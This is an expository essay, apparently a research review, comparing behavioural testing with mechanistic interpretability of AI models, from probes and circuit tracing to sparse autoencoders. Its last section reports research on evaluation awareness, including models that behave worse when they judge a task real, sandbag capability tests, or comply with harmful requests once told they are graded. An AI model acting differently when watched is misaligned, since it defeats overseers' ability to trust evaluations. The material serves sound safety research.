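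To tell the two states apart, you have to change the situation:

| Change | If the state is a belief | If the state is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| New stakes, same evidence | It should stay the same | It may change |
| New evidence, same stakes | It should change | It may stay the same |

The stakes don't vary in an ordinary set of sentences labelled true or false, so a probe that sorts the sentences correctly could have found either state, or something else, such as whether experts widely believe a sentence. In one case, probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not", so they hadn't found a general representation of truth.

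This criticism of existing probes seems right, but it doesn't favour behaviour over internals. Researchers could vary the stakes and take a probe reading each time. If the reading for "this mushroom is edible" stayed steady while the model's advice changed, that would be some evidence of a stable belief behind a changing acceptance. The advice alone would be harder to interpret, because the model's belief about the mushroom might have changed too. Researchers need varied situations whether they record outputs or internal activity. Friedman and Duede partly allow for this, since they say that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research task in itself, and they don't want work on internals to stop.

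Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about intentions. A model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as the final word in advance, while the alternative "cat" still influences what it writes. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep backup plans, and that researchers need to observe the model in many settings to decide what such a state does.

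### Varying the conversation

Their own method, which they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis, treats a language model as a participant in conversations and tests how its behaviour changes as the conversation does. They suggest varying four things:

- the model's training and its standing instructions;
- the prompt, which might ask for information, propose an idea or challenge the model;
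- the tools that the model can use, such as a search engine or email;
- the earlier parts of the conversation that the model can still see.

In one experiment, researchers asked models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. A company could use this result to decide how closely to monitor long conversations, without settling whether the models believe anything.

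Their other example is less convincing. When a model makes things up, its text tends to be more like a story than its other output, so they suggest giving story-like answers extra scrutiny. That might help on average, but it would miss a false answer written like a legal citation.

Friedman and Duede also want tests to be severe. A test of a hypothesis is usually called severe if the system would almost certainly fail it were the hypothesis false. Someone who guesses on 20 four-choice questions has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting 15 or more right, so a score that high is strong evidence against guessing. For capabilities, however, Friedman and Duede ask for tests on which a *failure* would almost certainly mean that the model lacks the capability in that context. This requirement is different and harder to meet, because a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt.

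Advocates of studying behaviour first accept that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and they regard slow, cautious progress as an advantage. This concedes a lot to people who want to study mechanisms first because they worry about untested situations.

### Testing the strategy as well as the score

Many AI benchmarks record only whether the system succeeded. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that testers should also find out how it succeeded. One of its examples is a pair of agents that fix software bugs. Suppose a calendar program never includes February 29, and the tests check 2024 and 2028. The first agent adds an exception for those two years, while the second adds the leap-year rule. Both programs pass every test, but the first will be wrong in 2032.

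They express the problem formally. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be two policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, let $M$ be the score, and let $\phi$ be the property that matters, such as robustness. The score doesn't identify the property if there are policies for which

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test $B$ is a further measurement, based on the agent's actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. For the calendar program, $B$ could be whether the fix works for a leap year outside the tests. The definition is permissive because a complete recording of everything an agent does could satisfy it, even if no one could tell from the recording which differences matter. The hard part is finding a $B$ that people can interpret.

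Robotics researchers have found controllers that earn equal reward but behave differently. One team restricted a controller to running each motor at full power at all times, in one direction or the other. It earned as much reward as ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks, but such jerky movements can damage a physical robot. Another team compared trained walking controllers with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

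Cherep and colleagues propose studying AI agents the same way, by examining their sequences of actions and changing one feature of the environment at a time. In experiments on shopping websites, they altered prices, ratings and other details, and found that leading agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these.

Such tests suggest that behavioural evaluation can often distinguish a robust method from a shortcut if testers look at more than the final answer, which weakens the complaint that it can't. But testers still have to think of the property to test, and a model that answers in a single step leaves few actions to examine. Cherep and colleagues regard interpretability as complementary. They suggest that behavioural tests could identify a pattern and interpretability researchers could then find out how the model produces it.

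### From a terabyte to a paragraph

Some critics doubt that people could understand a complete account of a large model's mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller one in the first place.

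Advocates of studying behaviour first compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule of air. They also cite the disappointing record of research into mechanisms, including Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. They warn that a short explanation of a model will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, a rule that correctly predicts a model's response to 99.9% of a million requests is wrong about a thousand of them.

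The argument about size counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not short explanations of particular things it does. No paragraph could contain every number in a city's phone book, but "the names are in alphabetical order" is short, true and useful. One person also doesn't have to understand the whole explanation. A team of engineers can understand an airliner even though none of them knows every part.

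Other researchers are less troubled by incomplete explanations. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar thinks explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models. Sarkar argues that this matters less than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends approximate explanations in hospitals, where they can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that researchers trust an account of a network if it keeps passing new experiments. It also warns that researchers who develop their methods on simple examples may find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic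 Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

Unusual cases are a more serious problem, but they affect summaries of behaviour just as much. A table of benchmark scores is also tiny compared with the model and doesn't measure how the model handles most rare requests. Complexity is therefore a reason to distrust any short summary of a model, whether it describes mechanisms or behaviour.

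Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. Chalmers also wants to describe a model's internals at a fairly high level, so they disagree with him less than the title of their article suggests.

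### People, lithium and anaesthesia

Another argument is that people apply a double standard to AI. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we demand too much transparency from automated decisions because we overestimate how transparent human ones are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons may be a rationalisation made up afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues would ask AI for the kind of reasons people give each other, not an account of its architecture.

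*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* points out that hospitals hire surgeons based on exams and experience, without scanning their brains, and that doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. The paper proposes that researchers judge every method of understanding AI by how well it predicts what models will do, including in unfamiliar conditions.

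A small pilot study supports the proposal. On new kinds of data, a probe of a small Google model had a Brier score of 0.501, while a method based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The probe did worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, and about as badly as a forecaster who is always certain but wrong half the time, who scores 0.5. But the study tested one simple kind of probe on one small model, so it's weak evidence about interpretability in general.

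Doctors have also trusted a proposed mechanism too much. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of how the disease spread implied that this would prevent its return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human minds may be as opaque as AI, but the ways in which they are opaque are similar from person to person and change little over time. People evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas developers train AI systems on very different data, for different purposes, and replace them quickly. A driving examiner who watches a learner for 40 minutes can assume that the learner will recognise a child in an unfamiliar coat, because nearly everyone who can see does. The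 examiner can't assume this about software that drove the same route equally well. Legg and Hutter's warning about giving IQ tests to computers is based on the same difference.

The comparison with medicine has similar limits. A successful trial of lithium helps predict how the next patient will respond because human bodies are alike and lithium is the same substance in every bottle. Test results for an AI model may be less reliable as a guide to later behaviour, because the company may change the model next month and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

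Defenders of the double-standard argument can also point out that we don't simply take people at their word. An article from Warwick Business School proposes that we cross-examine AI systems as we do people, by asking what would change their answers and checking whether their reasons stay the same from one day to the next. This could expose many inconsistencies, but consistent reasons can still be false, and Chalmers notes that the reasoning a model writes down often misrepresents why it gave an answer.

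Hill's reply gives us a reason to demand stronger evidence about AI than about people, but that evidence needn't be about mechanisms. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI, if it changed as slowly as we do, and if long observation had shown it to be as predictable as we are. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) likewise accepts that people may use an AI-discovered treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it. But it adds that people who rely on things nobody understands lose some of their ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. In medicine, some writers have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer interpretable AI even when it is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

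Testers can run the same AI model as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. If a model completes 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate on tasks like those is very probably below 3 in 10,000. No surgeon could provide that much evidence before starting work. But if the model is used a million times a day, that rate could still mean up to 300 serious failures a day, and every copy would have the same flaws.

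## Whether looking inside can tell apart models that behave alike

People who want to study mechanisms first worry about inputs nobody has tested, however many tests a model has passed. Their case requires that models can give the same answers on ordinary tests while computing them differently, and that researchers can find out which computation each model uses. Block's stored conversations show only that such a difference is conceivable, but experiments show that it also arises in networks people train. It is much less clear whether anyone can reliably detect the difference by looking inside the models.

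### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at some limit, so that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with a limit of 59. The networks learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, as Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found, but they seemed to use the circle in two different ways.

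On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30° further round, the two methods would compute 10 + 3 like this:

- The Clock method adds the angles. 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or one full turn plus 30°. The answer is 1.
- The Pizza method finds the point midway between the two numbers. This point lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Whenever two numbers add up to 1, their midpoint lies on the line through the centre that runs from 15° to 195°, so the network only has to work out which line it is on.

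The Pizza method has a weakness, which shows up in how far the midpoint is from the centre of a circle of radius 1:

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | none | 0 |

If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4%.

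A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with a simplified form of attention (the part that moves information between positions). When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention didn't show the pattern, so they concluded that this network used the Clock.

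### One algorithm or two

This became a standard example of networks that do the same task by different methods, but later work disputes it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that worked on the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups encoded midpoints, as the Pizza method requires. The supposed Clock network was also less active when its two numbers were far apart. The two designs were still almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

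Earlier that year, several of the same researchers had described what they think all these networks have in common. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' shared method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks one modular sum into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only hour from 0 to 11 that also does this is 1, so that is the answer. Since 59 is prime, a network can't split it into smaller factors, but it can narrow down the answer with several overlapping groups of numbers.

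Part of this disagreement is about how much detail to include. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can carry out the same search strategy even if one stores its data in a list and the other in a queue. A description that leaves out enough detail will fit any two programs that add correctly. But the disagreement is also factual, because Zhong and colleagues said that one network added angles at a particular stage, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny it. The networks have one layer and only add, yet experts who looked inside them disagreed about whether they contained two algorithms or one. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to compare the mechanisms of much larger models.

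### Same scores, different rules

Nobody has to settle that dispute to show that models with equal test scores can compute differently. If two models answer even one input differently, they aren't computing the same thing.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and in the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two copies agreed on 93% of the examples on average.

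McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst copies seem to have assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Even the best hadn't fully mastered the grammar, since guessing would score 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentence. Still, someone who chose a copy by its standard score could have ended up with one of the best or one of the worst at handling swapped sentences.

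A more recent experiment asks whether a model that predicts planets' positions has discovered gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best summarised its answers. According to Newton, the force is

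$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. For one group of solar systems, the search instead found that the force was proportional to $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Other groups gave other formulas, all of them wrong. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

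Vafa and colleagues chose this behavioural test because they considered the internals of large models hard to understand and an unreliable guide to what a model does with new data. But the test didn't explain why the transformer had failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside for the reason. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. A probe could recover only a distorted map of space from it, and a model without accurate distances can't learn a law that depends on distance.

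Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. A transformer given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler did. One given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces, as Isaac Newton did. Both can predict an undisturbed orbit. But if a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the positions from before the collision should cause errors in the first transformer's predictions, while Newton's method needs only the last two positions. In this case, looking inside the models revealed a cause that the behavioural test had missed, and suggested how to fix it.

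### Predicting a rule from the inside

Liu and colleagues knew which laws to look for. A harder test is to take many models that behave alike, look only at how they process familiar inputs, and predict how each will handle unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of brackets were well formed. They chose the training strings so that two different rules would work:

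| String | Equal numbers of ( and )? | Properly nested? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | No | No | Yes |
| `))((` | Yes | No | No |

A model could learn to count the brackets or to check the nesting. All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string, but some accepted strings like the last one, as the counting rule does, while others mostly rejected them. On unfamiliar strings, eighteen models went by the first bracket alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because they would have got about a quarter of them wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

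Using only familiar strings, the researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The researchers found no such head in about a third of the models that did so. Knowing whether a model had such a head also improved predictions based on its size and training settings. This is probably the most direct evidence that examining internals can distinguish models with the same test scores.

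However, the heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, models with one kind of head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but models with another kind got better. The second kind of head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though it made the model worse at doing so. Disabling the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings could have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

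*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a second example, in which Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 BERT copies by whether one copy's weights could be gradually changed into another's without passing through much worse models. The groups were essentially the same as those based on how the copies handled sentences with rearranged words. This method can show that two copies differ, but not which rule either one uses.

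Both groups of researchers already knew how the models might differ, and anyone who knows that can test for the difference more quickly by typing in `))((`. Looking inside the models would be far more valuable if it revealed a difference that nobody had thought of.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have found unexpected mechanisms in large models too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers 36 + 59. It does two things in parallel:

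1. One path estimates the total, at roughly 92.
2. Another path works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Someone who relied on the model's account would have been wrong about the mechanism, even though the answer was right.

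Behaviour could have provided a clue to the model's method. When the correct answer is 95, someone who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85, but a bad estimate combined with the right last digit could also give 105. A tester who saw answers like 105 might have suspected that the model was estimating. But if a model almost never gets such sums wrong, there are few mistakes to study.

The researchers checked their account by replacing the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should. The same feature also operated in texts that weren't arithmetic exercises, such as tables of measurements. This is good evidence that the path for the last digit is real, though not that the trace includes everything the model does.

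The tracing method also has serious limits. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains that researchers trace a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components imitate parts of the original model. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To trace a particular prompt, researchers add corrections for the replacement's errors, but nobody knows what those corrections represent. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. Even for a short prompt, a person needed hours to interpret the result.

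*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses for many kinds of addition, from ordinary sums to working out which month comes six months after August. The paper takes this as a reason to trust the model with untested sums, as long as it keeps using these neurons. Someone would have to check that it does, but monitoring 28 neurons is much easier than testing every possible sum.

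### Donkey Kong transistors

These successes would be less impressive if the same methods also produced convincing but wrong explanations. Researchers can check for this by applying a method to a system they already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the source of the earlier remark that neuroscientists' methods couldn't recover the design of a simple chip.

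In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains. When they disabled one transistor at a time, some were necessary for only one game. Each of these transistors does a tiny general-purpose job, such as part of one kind of calculation, that one game needs and the others don't, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods found real patterns in the chip's activity, such as the rhythm of its clock, but none of the methods revealed how the chip divides its work between arithmetic, memory and control.

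AI researchers have better tools than the ones in this study. They can intervene on combinations of components and run a model on millions of inputs instead of three games. But Jonas and Kording had a perfect record of every transistor and could disable any of them, so complete access doesn't guarantee understanding.

Another problem is that several explanations can pass the same tests. Suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase and is on when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts whether the lamp is on could check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. Or it could check whether either the upstairs switch alone or the downstairs switch alone is up. Both methods give the same answer for all four combinations of switch positions.

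In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions like this one, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many possible interpretations of each circuit. More worryingly, several incompatible algorithms also passed tests in which the researchers intervened on the network.

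Some explanations may still be better than others. Some of the circuits may also be duplicates, either of which can produce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation needn't be unique if people only want to predict or control a model. But uniqueness matters a great deal when comparing two models. If one model supports explanations A and B, and another supports B and C, a researcher who found only A in the first and only C in the second would wrongly conclude that the models worked differently.

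### Sparse autoencoders

Many claims about large models depend on first breaking their activity down into features, and for several years the most popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. It is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Given a list of activations $h$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

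where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is longer than $h$, and each entry gives the strength of one feature. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from training, which minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises the autoencoder when its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ differs from the original. The second penalises it for using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this second penalty. Anthropic used this method to find the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet that Amodei cited.

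The penalty makes the features easier to interpret, but the simplest description may not be the one the model uses. Suppose a model represents a dog as (1, 1) and a cat as (1, −1). An autoencoder could have one feature for dogs and one for cats. Or it could have a feature for pets, (1, 0), and two more for the difference between dogs and cats, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both lists reconstruct the activity perfectly. If every feature has length 1, the penalty for describing a dog is about 1.4 with the first list and 2 with the second, so training favours separate features for dogs and cats, even if the model's later layers use "pet" to decide whether to mention a vet.

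The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one model, only 30% of the features matched between autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since each autoencoder may find only some of the model's features. But this means that a company that fails to find a feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model lacks one.

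Lee and colleagues add that strengthening a feature often changes several behaviours at once and can affect similar inputs differently. A feature like that is hard to treat as a stable part of a mechanism.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. An ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations did better. This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders for that purpose, but not against every use. The team still considered them useful for exploring a model, and unlike a probe, they can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

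### Testing the methods that find circuits

Researchers now have standard tests for interpretability methods. InterpBench is a set of small models trained to contain known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method's answer is right. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, also covers ordinary language models. One of its tasks is to find where a model stores a particular intermediate value. On this task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best.

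These tests cover few behaviours. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, circuit research has mostly kept to a standard set of tasks because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to prepare. One of these tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which is much simpler than deceiving a customer.

The scores that researchers use to compare circuits may also be misleading. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They leave the circuit intact, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and measure how close the output probabilities stay to those of the full model. The replacements can be signals from a different prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

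In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether, in pairs of equal-sized circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. On most tasks, doing better meant giving the same answers as the full model more often. They took circuits from four automatic methods on four language tasks, and used signals from other prompts as replacements. The circuit with the higher score did worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

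A separate experiment used circuits made by altering ones that researchers had already identified. Replacing signals with zeros then gave much worse results. On a task about choosing a later year, the worse circuit scored higher 53.4% of the time, which is slightly worse than chance. In those cases, the rate at which the higher-scoring circuit gave a year that was actually later was more than 25 percentage points below the other circuit's. In InterpBench's models, a worse circuit sometimes scored higher than the known mechanism.

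Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals, which change the conditions the circuit works in. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favouring the better circuit in 96 of them.

Some of the errors may be less worrying, because the two measures can reasonably disagree. Suppose the full model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% is very close to the full model but has a different top answer, while one that gives 90% and 10% has the same top answer but much less accurate probabilities. Geng and colleagues accept that the measures needn't agree, though a gap of 25 points seems too large for a few near-ties to explain. Their own measure also replaces signals from the rest of the model, so it doesn't directly test whether a circuit is the real mechanism either.

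### What would settle the question

A convincing test would build on the experiment with brackets. One team would train a few hundred models, as large as the ones people use, that scored alike on ordinary tests but followed different rules elsewhere. Interpretability researchers would receive the models and some ordinary data, then write down how each model would behave on kinds of input the researchers hadn't seen. Another team, with the same time and money, would predict the same behaviour from behavioural tests. The test would resemble the audits in which one team alters a model and others look for the fault, but with enough models to measure success rates.

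If each prediction were a choice between two equally common rules, 65 correct out of 100 would be enough to rule out luck, since someone guessing would get at least 65 right less than once in 500 attempts. But beating chance would only extend Li and colleagues' result to larger models. To justify studying mechanisms first, the interpretability researchers would have to beat the behavioural testers by a clear margin, especially on rules that nobody had suspected. Separate groups looking inside the same model would also have to reach the same conclusion, and they haven't yet done so for a one-layer network that adds.

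A company that wanted to catch rare hidden faults would need much higher accuracy. Suppose one model in 1,000 has such a fault, and a method detects 96% of faulty models but wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 41, only one of them faulty. The flags could still help the company decide which models to test further. But a flagged model would be more likely faulty than sound only if the method wrongly flagged fewer than about one sound model in 1,000.

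## What each method finds when models may know they are being tested

Hidden faults are harder to find if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues count it among the limits of behavioural testing. Testers usually respond to doubts about a result by running more tests, but that doesn't help here.

Suppose a model causes a serious failure in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real, and in none of those it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 90% of tests. Out of 10,000 tests, it classifies 1,000 as real and causes a serious failure in 20 of them, so the measured failure rate is 0.2%. If it never mistakes a real task for a test, its failure rate in real use is 2%, ten times higher. Another 90,000 tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

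Models that know they are being tested may do worse as well as better, so testers can't correct for this by assuming that every result is too good. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model might behave badly because it realises that its actions have no real consequences, or deliberately do poorly on a test of its capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A test with an obvious grader would therefore have exaggerated how dangerous that model was in ordinary conversations.

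### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to measure systematically, in 2025, whether models can tell tests from real use. As Li and colleagues describe it, nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and judged whether each was a test. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

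Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a real need, and averaged the answers. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 would still rank about 11 in every 100 pairs the wrong way round, but it is easily accurate enough to distort test results.

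These figures depend a lot on how researchers measure them. All the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change which model seems most aware. The choice of question also matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from two work benchmarks, it almost never said the aim was to test a model, but it identified the same transcripts as tests about nine times out of ten when asked about their origin. These answers may be compatible, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks.

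*Xeno-Interpretability* suggests that evaluation awareness may be several loosely related things rather than one property. If so, it has the same construct validity problem as intelligence. A model could be good at recognising a published benchmark, poor at noticing that a company's files are fake, and unlikely to think about either unless asked. Li and colleagues measure only whether models can recognise tests when asked, and assume the models answer honestly.

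Developers also count how often models raise the possibility of a test without being asked:

- Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, says that the share of test conversations in which the model did this rose from 20% to 80% during training.
- OpenAI's November 2026 system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
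- Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models. They wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

An outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) takes the case from a report that Anthropic published that year. The evaluator's decision seems reasonable, but a model that never mentions being tested may still be aware of it, and a tester who reads only what the model writes can't tell whether it is.

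### Signs of test recognition inside a model

Heidari and colleagues therefore examined the activations of six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along the direction of that difference.

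The score separated real conversations from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because it comes from each model's best layer out of dozens, and some layers did worse than chance. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in subject and style, so the direction may partly track those differences. Random directions didn't separate the two groups as well, so the result is unlikely to be only luck.

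The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. On the honesty questions, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of it. The internal score also poorly predicted which answers hinted at it, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19. Heidari and colleagues conclude that what a model represents can differ from what it writes.

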